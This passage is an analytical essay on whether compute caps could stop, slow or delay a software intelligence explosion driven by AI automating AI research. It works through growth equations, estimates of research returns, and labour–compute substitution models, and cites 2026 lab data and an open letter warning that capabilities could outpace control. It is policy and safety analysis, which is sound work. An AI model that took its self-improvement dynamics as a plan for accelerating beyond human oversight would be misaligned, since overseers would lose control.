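# Whether compute caps can restrain a software-driven intelligence explosion

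## What a compute cap limits and how AI could advance without new hardware

A compute cap is a legal or agreed limit on the computing power ("compute") that a company or country may use for artificial intelligence (AI). Caps are appealing partly because compute comes from chips, which inspectors can count, and because better AI has so far needed much more compute. But AI also improves when people find better methods for training and running it. If AI systems learn to find those methods themselves, AI might advance quickly on existing chips, and a cap might then do much less than its supporters expect.

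### Compute and its uses

People count compute in two ways. The first is the total number of arithmetic operations a job takes, measured in FLOP (floating-point operations). Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry's hardware, estimates that the largest training run known by mid-2026, for the model Grok 4, took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The second is capacity, the number of operations a stock of hardware can perform per second (FLOP/s). Since AI chips differ, analysts convert capacity into H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would match it. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's data centres have roughly 1.7 million H100-equivalents, a figure it converted from the electric power the company has disclosed.

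The two measures relate as distance does to speed. One H100 performs around 10¹⁵ operations per second at its peak, so a fleet of OpenAI's size could in principle get through a Grok 4's worth of training in three or four days, and at realistic efficiency in a week or two. A limit on the size of any one training run therefore leaves such a company with most of the year's capacity free for other things. A limit on the fleet squeezes everything at once. (It also has to specify whose fleet. SpaceX rents some of its capacity to Anthropic and Google, as Epoch AI notes, so the owner of a chip and its user may be different companies.)

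Three uses of compute matter here. Companies use training compute to produce a model and experiment compute to test ideas for better algorithms and data. They use inference compute to run the finished model, mostly for customers but increasingly for their own research, where AI systems write code and run tests. "Research compute" covers all the compute a company uses to advance capabilities, whether for experiments, running AI researchers or training runs.

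Final training runs get most of the public attention but take a minority of research compute (Denain and Wu, 2026, *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*). Before the final run, a company pays for experiments at several scales, synthetic data, and models that it never releases. Epoch AI estimated from press reports that in 2025 Anthropic spent more on research compute as a whole than on inference to serve customers, about $4.1 billion compared with $2.7 billion.

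Experiments take so much compute because nobody can reliably tell by thinking alone whether a new training method works. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, says that researchers need compute to find out which of their ideas are good, and that compute is useless without researchers to come up with experiments worth running. Much of the disagreement about caps is over how strictly researchers and compute depend on each other.

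### Algorithmic efficiency and effective compute

Algorithmic efficiency, or software efficiency, is how much capability a given amount of compute yields. Suppose that in 2026 a company needs 10²⁶ FLOP to train a model that passes some exam, and its researchers later learn to train an equally good model with a quarter of that. Algorithmic efficiency has risen fourfold. The company can now train an equally good model with less compute, or use the full 10²⁶ FLOP to train a better one, about as good as a model that would have taken 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP with 2026 methods. That larger figure is the the run's *effective compute*, which is actual compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency relative to a reference year. Effective compute can therefore quadruple while the company complies with a cap of 10²⁶ FLOP.

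Running models works the same way. If each copy needs a quarter of the compute, the same chips run four times as many copies.

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) draws on an Epoch estimate that training efficiency for language models doubled about every 8 months between 2012 and 2023, with a confidence interval from 5 to 14 months. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) uses a more recent doubling time of about 4.5 months. A fourfold gain would therefore take about 16 months at the older rate and about 9 months at the newer one.

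According to Epoch AI, compute for the largest language-model training runs has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, or 2.3 doublings a year. Software adds another 1.5 doublings a year if its doubling time is 8 months, or 2.7 if it is 4.5 months. If training compute stopped growing but researchers kept finding improvements at the same pace, between two fifths and a little over half of the growth in effective compute (counted in doublings) would continue.

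That condition may not hold. Researchers found those improvements while their compute was growing, and some improvements help mainly in large training runs. Chan and colleagues give the example of the transformer, the network design behind today's language models. Its advantage is large at high training compute and fairly small at low training compute.

*Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) estimates that a thousandfold increase in effective compute has recently produced a jump like the one from GPT-2 to GPT-3, or from GPT-3 to GPT-4. If software alone kept doubling effective compute every 4.5 months, it would achieve the ten doublings needed for a thousandfold increase in a little under four years. This measure is rough because some software advances give a model abilities that its predecessors lacked, which are hard to express as compute saved.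 Forethought cites the step from a bare text predictor to a usable assistant.

### A loop that runs on the same chips

At a steady pace, with people doing most of the research, each jump would take four years. Some people worry, and others hope, that AI systems will take over the research and progress will speed up. The mathematician I. J. Good argued in 1965 that a machine better than people at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines, and that an "intelligence explosion" would follow. In the narrower version that matters for compute caps, AI systems develop better algorithms, which the company uses to train better AI systems, or run more copies of the ones it has, on the chips it already owns. Those systems then do more research.

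Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, equates the quantity of AI labour with the compute that runs it multiplied by the efficiency of the AI. A cap limits the compute, but the software feedback loop can still increase efficiency. Ord points out that, read strictly, this equation describes an explosion of labour, with ever more workers of the same quality. A company could also use its efficiency gains to make the workers smarter, and would presumably do some of both.

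The starting workforce of AI researchers could already be very large. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's inference capacity can generate about 10¹³ tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write) per day. In a benchmark of AI research tasks, models produced about 500,000 tokens on runs of up to eight hours, roughly a human working day. At that rate, OpenAI's capacity could supply 20 million researcher-days of work per day. Allowing for a tenfold error in either direction, they give a range of 2 million to 200 million, compared with the thousands of researchers whom the leading companies employ. The estimate assumes that an expert-level AI researcher would need no more compute to run than today's systems do, and that all of the inference capacity goes to research, with none left for customers. It also doesn't account for the experiments that these AI researchers would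 run.

In a *software intelligence explosion*, the loop sustains itself, so AI progress keeps accelerating through better software while hardware stays fixed. "Software" here includes data, training environments and the tools around a model, as well as algorithms. Ord also counts weaker cases as self-improvement, where AI only multiplies the speed of progress by some factor or the gains soon fade. The outcome depends on whether each round of improvement outweighs the growing difficulty of the next, which economists model with a growth equation.

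Chan and colleagues name four frictions that could weaken the loop: ideas get harder to find; some tasks may be hard to automate; some processes take time, especially training runs, which can last three months or more; and research needs data as well as compute for experiments. The first three would exist with or without a cap. A cap mainly affects the fourth and the number of AI researchers a company can run.

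Besides the software loop, Davidson and colleagues describe one in which AI could design better chips and another in which AI and robots could build more chip factories. A limit on total hardware blocks both almost by definition, because they add FLOP/s, which the limit counts. The limit doesn't count better algorithms, so the software loop is harder to regulate. The software loop is also the fastest. They estimate its main delay at about 3 months, the time it takes to train a new leading model, and less for improvements made after the main training. Replacing existing chips with better ones would take many months, and building factories takes years. Davidson and colleagues also expect AI to automate software research first, because the work is entirely virtual and AI companies have direct access to their own workflows.

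### How much research AI did by late 2026

None of this was a remote prospect by the second half of 2026. At Anthropic, AI systems' share of approved code rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026. The share of research and development that AI carried out with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. Chan and colleagues rely on both figures.

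The 26% figure comes from Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, and a Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), describes the method. Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July, had its own model Claude investigate how staff carried them out, and had a separate Claude grade the degree of automation on a scale from no AI involvement to full autonomy. The 26% is work at the second-highest level, where AI does most of a task from a general instruction and people supervise. No work reached the top level, and over 90% reached at least the level of collaboration. Because Claude was grading Anthropic's reliance on Claude, the exact percentage deserves some caution, but the direction seems hard to doubt.

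OpenAI's figures support the same conclusion. *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August 2026 OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday, and that each active experimenter was running more experiments than at any time since tracking began in January 2025. OpenAI's compute also grew a lot over that period, which makes the increase in experiments hard to interpret. People still set the priorities and decided which results to pursue.

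It was less clear whether all this had made AI itself improve faster. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, contrasted Anthropic's benchmarking, which put its Mythos models on a new and steeper trend, with Epoch AI's independent benchmarking, which showed no recent speed-up as of August 2026. Some observers also doubt that heavy use of AI in research is the start of the loop. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, reports their view that it is useful but rather ordinary, more like the arrival of modern programming languages or the spreadsheet.

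On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). More than 1,300 people eventually signed it by IFP's count, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. The letter argues that the companies may be close to automating AI research, that capabilities could then advance faster than anyone's ability to understand or control them, and that competition keeps any company or country from slowing down alone. It asks the US government to support an international effort to build tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

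The letter doesn't propose a compute cap or any other specific tool. IFP reasonably calls "pacing" vague and adds that a paced frontier might still move much faster than today's. A cap is still an obvious candidate because hardware is the input that outsiders can see most easily.

### Stopping, slowing and delaying

Informed people make claims about such a cap that seem to contradict each other. Forethought argues that if a software intelligence explosion is possible, hardware constraints are irrelevant to whether AI becomes extremely powerful very quickly. Anthropic describes a scenario of full self-improvement, reported by The Decoder in June 2026, in which compute is the only limit on the pace of progress. OpenAI calls compute a "gating factor" that may matter more as other bottlenecks shrink.

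Much of the contradiction goes away once we specify how the cap is supposed to affect the loop. In a hypothetical case without a cap, AI systems take over a company's research in January 2028, and software efficiency rises a hundredfold within a year.

- A cap *stops* the loop if the gains peter out: efficiency rises fivefold, say, and after that each improvement takes longer than the last. This could happen if good research needs ever larger experiments and the chips for them never come.
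- A cap *slows* the loop if the hundredfold gain still arrives but takes four years, because fewer AI researchers are sharing fewer experiments.
- A cap *delays* the loop if AI takes over research in the middle of 2029 instead, perhaps because the company could not train a good enough system sooner, and the hundredfold gain then follows within a year, just as it would have done.

Fixed hardware could fail to stop an explosion and still set its speed, so Forethought and Anthropic may both be right.

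The three outcomes differ greatly in value, and only a stop removes the need to hurry. A delay gives people more time before anyone has seen the systems in question. A slowdown gives them more time while the systems are appearing and they can test them, and each month gained then is probably worth more to anyone trying to keep control.

In economics, a constraint binds if loosening it would change what someone does. Almost any serious cap would bind in this sense, since AI companies would buy more chips if they could. That standard is too low here, because a company might respond to a cap by cutting service to customers and moving the freed chips into research, and still start the loop on the same date and run it at the same speed as it would have without the cap. Whether a cap binds therefore needs to be checked separately for each outcome, and evidence that settles the question for one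 may be irrelevant to the other two.

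## Whether self-improvement on fixed hardware speeds up or slows down

Each gain in software efficiency lets a company run more AI researchers on the same chips, but it also uses up an idea, and the next gain will probably be harder to find. Whether progress speeds up or slows down depends on which effect is stronger.

In their 2025 report for Forethought, Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson use a toy model to show how self-improvement on fixed hardware could slow down or speed up. A company starts with one AI researcher, which writes one paper a month, and two papers are enough to double software efficiency. After two months, the same hardware runs two researchers. If each doubling requires three times as many papers as the one before, the second takes six papers and three months, and the third takes 18 papers and four and a half months. Progress slows even though the workforce keeps growing. If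 each doubling requires only one and a half times as many papers as the one before, the second takes a month and a half, the third takes a little over a month, and an infinite series of doublings would take eight months in total.

Progress accelerates if each doubling of efficiency takes less than twice as much research as the last. This threshold is useful even though nobody expects infinitely many doublings, since real algorithms have limits.

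### The growth equation

Economists often describe research with an equation that Charles Jones introduced in 1995. Ord writes it for AI roughly as follows, with A for software efficiency and L for research labour:

dA/dt = δ · L^λ · A^(1−β)

The left side is the speed at which efficiency improves, and δ is a constant. The exponent λ is at most 1. If it is below 1, doubling the number of researchers working at the same time less than doubles progress, because they duplicate one another's work. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find.

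Once AI does all the research, L is simply C · A, where C is the compute that runs the AI researchers. Substituting that and dividing by A gives the growth rate of efficiency:

(dA/dt) / A = δ · C^λ · A^(λ−β)

If λ is larger than β, the growth rate rises as A rises, and the loop accelerates without any new hardware; if λ is smaller, growth slows. The ratio λ/β is called the *returns to software research*, or r, and is the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research input doubles. At r = 2, doubling all the research ever done would quadruple efficiency.

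If researchers don't duplicate work (λ = 1), each doubling of efficiency takes 2^(1/r) times as much research as the one before. A workforce twice as large does that research, so the doubling takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long. This factor is 0.89 for r = 1.2 and 1.35 for r = 0.7. It applies at every doubling, so small differences compound. The table uses Forethought's illustrative assumption that the first doubling after AI takes over research takes one month.

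| r | Length of each doubling relative to the last | Time for ten doublings | Length of the tenth doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1.35 | 53 months | 14 months |
| 1 | 1 | 10 months | 1 month |
| 1.2 | 0.89 | 6 months | 11 days |
| 3 | 0.63 | under 3 months | 11 hours |

Ten doublings are a thousandfold gain. With r = 1.2, a company would achieve that gain in half a year and would then be improving its software about three times as fast as at the start. With r = 0.7, it would need almost four and a half years. That is only a little faster than the recent pace, which Forethought estimates at one doubling about every six months, or ten in five years.

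But the gains at r = 0.7 come early. The first five doublings take about ten months and multiply efficiency by 32. Forethought very roughly equates that with a year of recent progress in leading AI systems from better software, better chips and higher spending combined. So even if self-improvement keeps slowing down, systems that can already do AI research could make a year's worth of progress, at the usual pace, with no new chips. Plans to freeze hardware once such systems exist should probably allow for that progress.

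The amount of compute, C, affects the growth rate but doesn't appear in r. Suppose a cap leaves the company with a tenth of the chips. With λ = 1, the first doubling takes ten months instead of one, and at r = 1.2 the ten doublings take a little over five years instead of six months. But each doubling still takes 0.89 times as long as the one before. If duplication is serious, the slowdown is smaller, because the lost researchers were adding less. At λ = 0.5, a tenfold cut slows the company only about threefold. In this model, a cap can greatly slow the loop but never stop it. This result depends on an assumption many people reject, that research needs chips only to run the researchers and none for experiments.

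### Estimates of r

Researchers can estimate r before full automation, because human research should follow the same equation. If efficiency and research input both grow at steady rates, r is the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research input. For algorithms in general, according to Forethought, efficiency on problems with large datasets improved by a median of 28% a year, while US programming jobs and computer science degrees grew by about 7% a year. That gives an r of 4, though Forethought says to treat this estimate with great caution.

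The early estimates for fields closer to AI came from Epoch AI, whose *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* introduced new techniques for making them. The central estimate for computer vision was 1.4, with a range of 0.8 to 2.4, using the number of researchers in the field as the input. Other central estimates ran from 0.8 for computer chess to 3.5 for programs that solve logic problems. The estimates don't cover language modelling and are now mainly of historical interest.

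They still matter because Forethought built its own estimate on them. It raised r by up to a factor of two for improvements made after the main training, such as better prompting and tools, and by perhaps another factor of two for abilities that efficiency measures miss. This gave a best guess of 1 to 4. Forethought then lowered the guess to between 0.5 and 2, because researchers had made the historical gains while their hardware was growing. Each adjustment is a judgement, and any one could move r from one side of 1 to the other.

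Later estimates cover language models directly. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, measured research input by the number of published papers on natural language processing. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, lists their result as 1.89, with a range of 1.07 to 3.21. This is the most favourable recent evidence for an explosion, since the whole range lies above 1.

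The calculation is also weaker than it looks, as Ho and Whitfill explain. It measures research input using papers on language, which leave out some of the work in other fields that improved language models. For example, residual connections, a component of the transformer, owe a lot to research on computer vision. The output is software efficiency, and nobody has a year-by-year record of it, only an average growth rate, so the calculation has to assume that progress was constant.

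Ho and Whitfill therefore tried a second method with OpenAI's own inputs since late 2022. The company's staff grew about 2.3-fold a year and its spending on compute about 3.7-fold, while training efficiency across the industry improved about threefold. If compute counts for two thirds of research input and staff for one third, roughly their shares of the research budget, r comes out at 0.96. This method has the opposite gap, since it leaves out academic research that OpenAI drew on. Academic inputs probably grew more slowly than OpenAI's, and counting them would raise r. (Ho and Whitfill would also divide every estimate by three if a shortage of experiment compute holds research back to a moderate degree, which puts all of them below 1.)

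They have doubts about the equation too. Economists developed it for whole economies, where inputs and productivity grow by a few percent a year, but automated research might increase its inputs by orders of magnitude in a few years. The equation also puts no limit on how much research can happen in parallel. It implies that infinitely many researchers would make infinite progress at once, although some experiments take weeks to run and some ideas depend on earlier ones.

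### Efficiency and capability

Tadepalli starts from another odd implication of the equation. Because the equation measures researchers as a single quantity, enough weak ones can replace any strong one. Some number of first-year computer science students would then do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Similarly, a company could make up for an AI model's inability to do some part of the research by running more copies of it, which seems wrong.

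Tadepalli's model instead divides AI research into many tasks and separates two kinds of improvement. *Capability* is the share of tasks that AI can do at all. *Efficiency* is how much output a unit of compute yields on those tasks. A model that writes better code with the same compute counts as more efficient here, though people don't usually use the word this way. The tasks are complements, so plenty of one only partly makes up for a lack of another. An explosion therefore needs both capability and efficiency to improve fast enough.

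If AI becomes far more efficient but no more capable, it needs very little compute for the tasks it can do, and research is limited by how fast people can do the rest. In Tadepalli's model, unlimited AI labour can raise research output by a factor of at most 1/(1−α)^(1/(1−σ)), where α is the share of tasks that AI can do and σ, the elasticity of substitution, describes how easily one task can replace another. At Tadepalli's central value for σ, 0.61, an AI that can do half the tasks raises output at most sixfold, however many copies the company runs. An AI that can do 90% of them raises output at most about 370-fold.

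If capability rises sharply but efficiency doesn't improve, AI can do nearly everything, but the company has limited compute to run it on. Each newly automated task takes compute from the others. Tadepalli compares efficiency gains to population growth for AI researchers. Without those gains, the AI workforce stays the same size, and its progress slows as new ideas get harder to find.

Each of the two kinds of improvement has its own version of r, and the smaller one determines whether the loop accelerates. In this model, an explosion is possible even though people keep some of the tasks forever, provided their share shrinks quickly enough.

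#### The calibration

To calculate efficiency returns, Tadepalli combined four estimates of how fast algorithms improve. Tadepalli gave half the weight to the fall in the compute needed to run a model that reaches a given score on GPQA Diamond, a benchmark of graduate-level science questions, which was about 3.2-fold a year after correcting for cheaper hardware. The other half went to three estimates of training efficiency. The combined rate was 0.92 in natural-log units, or 2.5-fold a year. Research staff at the leading companies grew by 0.86 in the same units, or about 2.4-fold a year. Dividing 0.92 by 0.86 gives efficiency returns of 1.07, just above the threshold, with a 95% interval from 0.45 to 2.52.

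Capability returns were harder to estimate, because nobody has published a list of AI research tasks that shows which ones AI can do. Tadepalli inferred them from time horizons. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI, measures a model's time horizon as the time a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. Time horizons have doubled every 131 days since 2023. Tadepalli attributed 46% of that growth to software and estimated from METR's task data that each doubling automates about 60% of the work still left to people. This gives capability returns of 3.45, with an interval from 0.60 to 8.22. The estimate is weaker than it looks, because the 60% figure comes from only 15 tasks longer than four hours, and those tasks have automatic scoring and a clear scope, unlike much real research.

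Tadepalli then ran the calculation 200,000 times with inputs drawn from their plausible ranges:

| Result | Share of draws |
|---|---|
| Both efficiency and capability improve fast enough (explosion) | 49% |
| Only capability improves fast enough | 37% |
| Only efficiency improves fast enough | 7% |
| Neither improves fast enough | 7% |

The 49% is the share of draws from ranges chosen to span the published evidence, and Tadepalli warns against quoting it as the probability of a software intelligence explosion. It is near one half mainly because the central estimate for efficiency is so close to 1.

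The rate of efficiency progress is the largest source of uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs. Learning its true value would remove 45% of that uncertainty, while learning all five other inputs together would remove 24%. The rest comes from the way the inputs interact. An explosion occurs in none of the fifth of draws with the slowest efficiency progress, compared with 85% of the fifth with the fastest.

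The four estimates behind the efficiency rate differ enough to change whether self-improvement speeds up or slows down, and which of them is closest to the truth on fixed hardware matters more than anything else in the calibration. The GPQA Diamond estimate alone would put efficiency returns at about 1.4. One of the training estimates counts only improvements that work equally well at any scale, and it puts progress at about 9% a year. Used alone, it would put returns at about 0.1, and the loop would fizzle almost immediately. The other two would put returns between 1 and 1.2. The central figure of 1.07 comes from a weighted average of all four.

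As in the simpler equation, the amount of compute doesn't appear in either condition for an explosion. Tadepalli suggests that a government wanting to slow AI should target efficiency progress, and calculates that lowering efficiency returns by about 6% would rule out an explosion at the central estimate. A government would probably struggle to do that directly, because efficiency gains are largely ideas. A compute cap might do it indirectly by cutting the experiments that produce those ideas, but Tadepalli's model leaves out experiment compute, so it doesn't show whether this would work.

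It also leaves out AI with better research judgement than any human. Such an AI would count only as more efficient at choosing research directions. The 49% will seem too low to people who expect such judgement to drive an explosion, and too high to those who think experiments are the bottleneck.

### The time it takes to train a new model

So far we have assumed that each improvement takes effect as soon as the researchers find it. In practice, many improvements take effect only in a newly trained model, and a leading model takes about three months to train. If that never changed, a company could train at most four generations a year, however clever its AI researchers became. Some sceptics think this limit rules out an intelligence explosion.

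The main reply is that a company can use part of its efficiency gains to shorten its training runs. Forethought points out that if a company's algorithms become 30 times as efficient, it could make its next training run a third as long and still have a tenfold gain left for a better model. If it does this every time, the runs keep getting shorter and self-improvement keeps speeding up.

This slows acceleration, and Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) estimates by how much. In its central case, software has to double about five times before the pace of progress doubles, which corresponds to an r of 1.25. With retraining, software has to double six times, five to make research twice as fast and a sixth to halve the length of the training run. Acceleration then takes only about 20% longer. The effect is larger when progress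 would otherwise have been very fast. If one doubling of software were enough to double the pace, retraining would raise the requirement to two.

A simple simulation in the same note gives a much longer delay. If the first training run after AI takes over research lasts 100 days, the explosion takes about 16 months instead of 5. If the first run lasts 30 days, the explosion takes about twice as long as it would without retraining. The results differ because the 20% figure assumes that companies will already have shortened their training runs as AI gradually took over research, whereas a sudden takeover would leave them with long runs at the start of the explosion. The note concludes that an explosion in under ten months is unlikely if training still takes three months at the start, unless improvements that need no retraining are large. It presents these results as rough, and they depend on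 companies being able to shorten training by splitting it over many chips.

Ord took the argument further in August 2026. The growth equation treats improvement as continuous, but each round of a real feedback loop takes time, which Ord calls the loop's *generation time*. If the generation time has a lower limit, even a short one, only finitely many rounds fit into a year, so growth can't become infinite in finite time, however large the gain from each round. Ord thinks a lower limit is very likely. Some loops are extremely short, such as an AI rewriting the tools around itself, but they improve only a small part of the system and would probably run out of gains quickly if the underlying model stayed the same. Forethought expects more progress from such improvements than Ord does.

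I find Ord's argument convincing as mathematics, and it offers little comfort in practice.

If each generation took at least two weeks and doubled efficiency, software could improve up to about 67-million-fold in a year, unless it first reached the limits of what algorithms can do. Even if AI only made research ten times as fast, with no acceleration after that, a company would make a decade of ordinary progress every year.

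A cap can also slow the loop by lengthening generation time. A company with a tenth of the chips needs ten times as long for the same training run, or has to do a smaller one. Ord suggests requiring the leading companies to report their generation times, because measurements of r can't settle whether growth will run away. That depends on how returns behave over the whole process, and they can be measured only for the part that has already happened.

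## Whether more AI researchers can make up for missing experiment compute

The simple growth equation includes chips only as a way to run AI researchers. Those researchers also need chips to test their ideas, and the main argument that a compute cap would bind is based on that need. When software efficiency doubles, a company can run twice as many AI researchers, but their experiments still share the same hardware.

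In Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Tom Davidson examines the sceptics' argument that machine learning is an empirical field, so past a certain point a company gains little from researchers who design experiments it can't run. In their view, careful design gets more out of the compute for a while, but ideas get harder to find, so each new one takes more experiments than the last. Once the researchers have eliminated the waste, progress on fixed hardware slows down.

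### Substitutes and complements

Economists have a standard formula for combining two inputs, the constant-elasticity-of-substitution (CES) production function. Applied to AI research, it is:

Y = [α · K^ρ + (1−α) · L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Y is the pace of software progress, K is experiment compute, and L is research labour, human and AI together. All three equal 1 today. The weight α is the importance of compute at today's mix: 1% more compute raises the pace by α%. The parameter ρ describes how easily one input replaces the other. Many economists prefer the elasticity of substitution, σ = 1/(1−ρ). (In Tadepalli's model, σ described how easily one research task replaces another. Here it is about labour and compute.)

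If ρ is above 0, labour and compute are *substitutes*, and enough labour makes up for any shortage of compute. If ρ is below 0, they are *complements*, and adding labour without adding compute eventually stops helping, as when a bakery with one oven hires its hundredth baker.

If α = 0.5 and ρ = −0.2, then as labour (L) grows without limit, L^ρ approaches zero and the pace approaches (0.5 · K^−0.2)^−5, which is 32 · K. With today's compute (K = 1), unlimited labour raises the pace at most 32-fold. This ceiling is proportional to compute, so a tenfold compute cut lowers it to 3.2 times today's pace.

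At ρ = 0 the formula simplifies to the Cobb-Douglas rule. With exponents of 0.55 for labour (L) and 0.45 for compute (K), the pace is Y = L^0.55 · K^0.45. Adding labour can raise the pace without limit, because each doubling raises it by another 46%. A tenfold cut in experiment compute lowers the pace to about 35% of what it was, and 6.6 times as much labour offsets the cut.

The table gives labour and compute equal weight throughout.

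| ρ | σ | Highest pace with today's compute | Highest pace with a tenth of it | Labour that offsets the tenfold cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.5 | 2 | 0.2 | no amount |
| −0.4 | 0.71 | 5.7 | 0.57 | no amount |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 32 | 3.2 | 81 times |
| −0.1 | 0.91 | 1,024 | 102 | 20 times |
| 0 | 1 | no ceiling | no ceiling | 10 times |

After a tenfold cut in experiment compute, adding enough AI researchers can restore the earlier pace only if ρ is above about −0.3.

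A real cap would also take away chips that run the AI researchers. If a company whose researchers are all AI loses nine tenths of everything, L falls tenfold along with K. Software efficiency then has to rise 66-fold under the Cobb-Douglas rule before the company regains its old pace, and 810-fold at ρ = −0.2. (Both figures assume that better software doesn't make experiments cheaper, which Davidson disputes.)

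### When fixed hardware stops the loop

A ceiling on the pace of progress doesn't stop progress, since a company could in principle stay near the ceiling forever. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) combined the CES function with the growth equation to work out when software efficiency grows explosively on fixed hardware. They found that this depends on r and on β, which measures how quickly ideas get harder to find.

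- If labour and compute are substitutes, the condition is r > 1.
- Under the Cobb-Douglas rule, r has to exceed 1 divided by labour's exponent. With an exponent of 0.55, that is 1.8.
- If they are complements, β has to be negative, which means that ideas get easier to find as the field advances.

Whitfill and Wu consider a negative β fairly implausible, because human researchers alone could then set off an explosion. Smith (2026) reports in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* that the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas found that AI progress has sped up but each unit of it takes more research spending. They concluded that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find, which also points to a positive β.

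The Cobb-Douglas condition is also hard to meet. Among recent estimates of r for language models, Ho and Whitfill's 1.89 barely meets it, and Tadepalli's 1.07 for efficiency returns falls well short.

If labour and compute are complements, freezing hardware eventually stops the acceleration, but the pace could rise a lot first. At ρ = −0.2 and today's compute, a thousand times today's labour raises the pace tenfold, and a hundred thousand times raises it twentyfold. With a tenth of the compute, the same amounts of labour would raise it only 1.5-fold and 2.4-fold. A freeze alone could therefore come too late to help much, while a deep cut would hold the company close to today's pace.

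### Borrowed estimates and Davidson's replies

When this debate began, nobody had measured ρ for AI research, so sceptics used estimates from other parts of the economy. Ege Erdil and others at Epoch AI pointed to a 2014 study by the economists Oberfield and Raval, who put σ for US manufacturing at 0.7, which implies a ρ of about −0.4. At that value, Epoch AI argued, a software-only explosion would stall before efficiency improved tenfold. Davidson couldn't tell how Epoch AI arrived at the tenfold figure, but agrees that ρ = −0.4 would limit progress to about six times today's pace. Other estimates of ρ that Forethought cites range from −1.2 to −0.15, which would limit progress to between roughly 2 and 100 times today's pace.

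Some of Davidson's replies only weaken this evidence. The studies typically cover cases in which the ratio of labour to capital varies about twofold. An explosion would change it by several orders of magnitude, and nobody has tested the formula over anything like that range. This is a good reason to distrust ρ = −0.4, but not by itself a reason to expect a higher value.

Other replies do support a higher ρ. Studies covering longer periods tend to find a value closer to 0. Charles Jones has suggested that the bottleneck loosens once firms have had time to invent production methods that suit a new mix of inputs. That may take factories years, but AI researchers who think much faster than people might reorganise their work in days or weeks.

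The manufacturing studies also measure the effect of hiring more workers, but AI researchers would get smarter and faster as well as more numerous. Davidson cites a survey in which eight human AI researchers guessed how much faster AI would progress if everyone at a company were as good as its best employee instead of its median one. The median answer was six times. Eight guesses are weak evidence, but if they are about right, people as good as today's best would already reach the maximum speedup that ρ = −0.4 allows, and AI systems far better than any person would add nothing more, which seems hard to believe.

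Davidson makes a similar argument about the ceilings. With trillions of superhuman researchers, a company could run smaller experiments, stop the unpromising ones early and optimise every part of its software. Most of this has no close equivalent in a washing machine factory. Davidson finds a ceiling below 10 implausible and one below 30 somewhat implausible, which puts ρ between −0.2 and 0. But this is an intuition about the quantity in dispute, and Davidson grants that a sceptic could reasonably defend a low ceiling.

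Researchers might also improve AI in several different ways, such as extrapolating from small experiments, building better tools around existing models, or using models to generate better training data. In the CES formula, the scarcest input limits progress, but a company needs only one of these approaches to succeed. Davidson expects it to choose the one that depends least on compute.

Davidson concludes that compute probably won't block an explosion in its early stages but could well do so after a few orders of magnitude of progress. Davidson expects the exact value of ρ between −0.2 and 0 to matter little until labour has grown about 100,000-fold. It matters somewhat sooner than that, because with a thousand times the labour the pace is already three times as high at ρ = 0 as at ρ = −0.2. Davidson very tentatively puts the chance of a 100,000-fold rise in effective training compute within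 a year, on existing hardware, at 10% to 40%.

### Whether today's labour and compute are in balance

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, objects that setting K and L to 1 and weighting them equally implicitly assumes that companies today are short of labour and compute to the same degree. That would be quite a coincidence, since compute has grown much faster than the number of researchers.

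Greenblatt imagines a company that has all of today's chips but only one researcher, who thinks ten times as slowly as a normal person. An economist could set the company's labour and compute to 1, apply ρ = −0.4, and conclude that no number of brilliant researchers would make its AI progress six times as fast. Real companies obviously progress far more than six times as fast as this imagined one would.

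The choice of α, the weight on compute, can matter as much as the choice of ρ, though people argue about it much less. With ρ held at −0.2, the ceiling is 32 if α is 0.5, 1,024 if α is 0.25, and about 4 if α is 0.75. With the two-thirds weight that Ho and Whitfill gave compute, unlimited labour could raise the pace at most 7.6-fold, and after a tenfold cut in compute, no amount of labour could restore today's pace.

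Davidson defends the equal weights as roughly right. Companies pay very high salaries for top researchers, and those researchers keep asking for more compute, so neither more researchers nor more compute can be close to useless.

Greenblatt also argues from history that compute for AI experiments has grown by about eight orders of magnitude since 2012, while labour has grown by only three or four. If the two were strong complements, companies would by now have far more compute than their researchers could use and would be spending a shrinking share of their budgets on it, but that share has grown. Davidson accepts this as strong evidence against the simple form of the formula but thinks it is weaker evidence against a version that counts large experiments instead of raw compute.

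### Experiments close to the size of the largest models

Much of the disagreement is about what researchers need compute for. Davidson argues that they need it to run experiments, which take less compute as algorithms improve. If efficiency doubles, a company can test ideas on twice as many models of a given capability with the same chips. Research labor and the number of experiments then grow together, and the ceiling rises with them. The value of ρ therefore no longer matters, and the loop accelerates whenever r is above 1.

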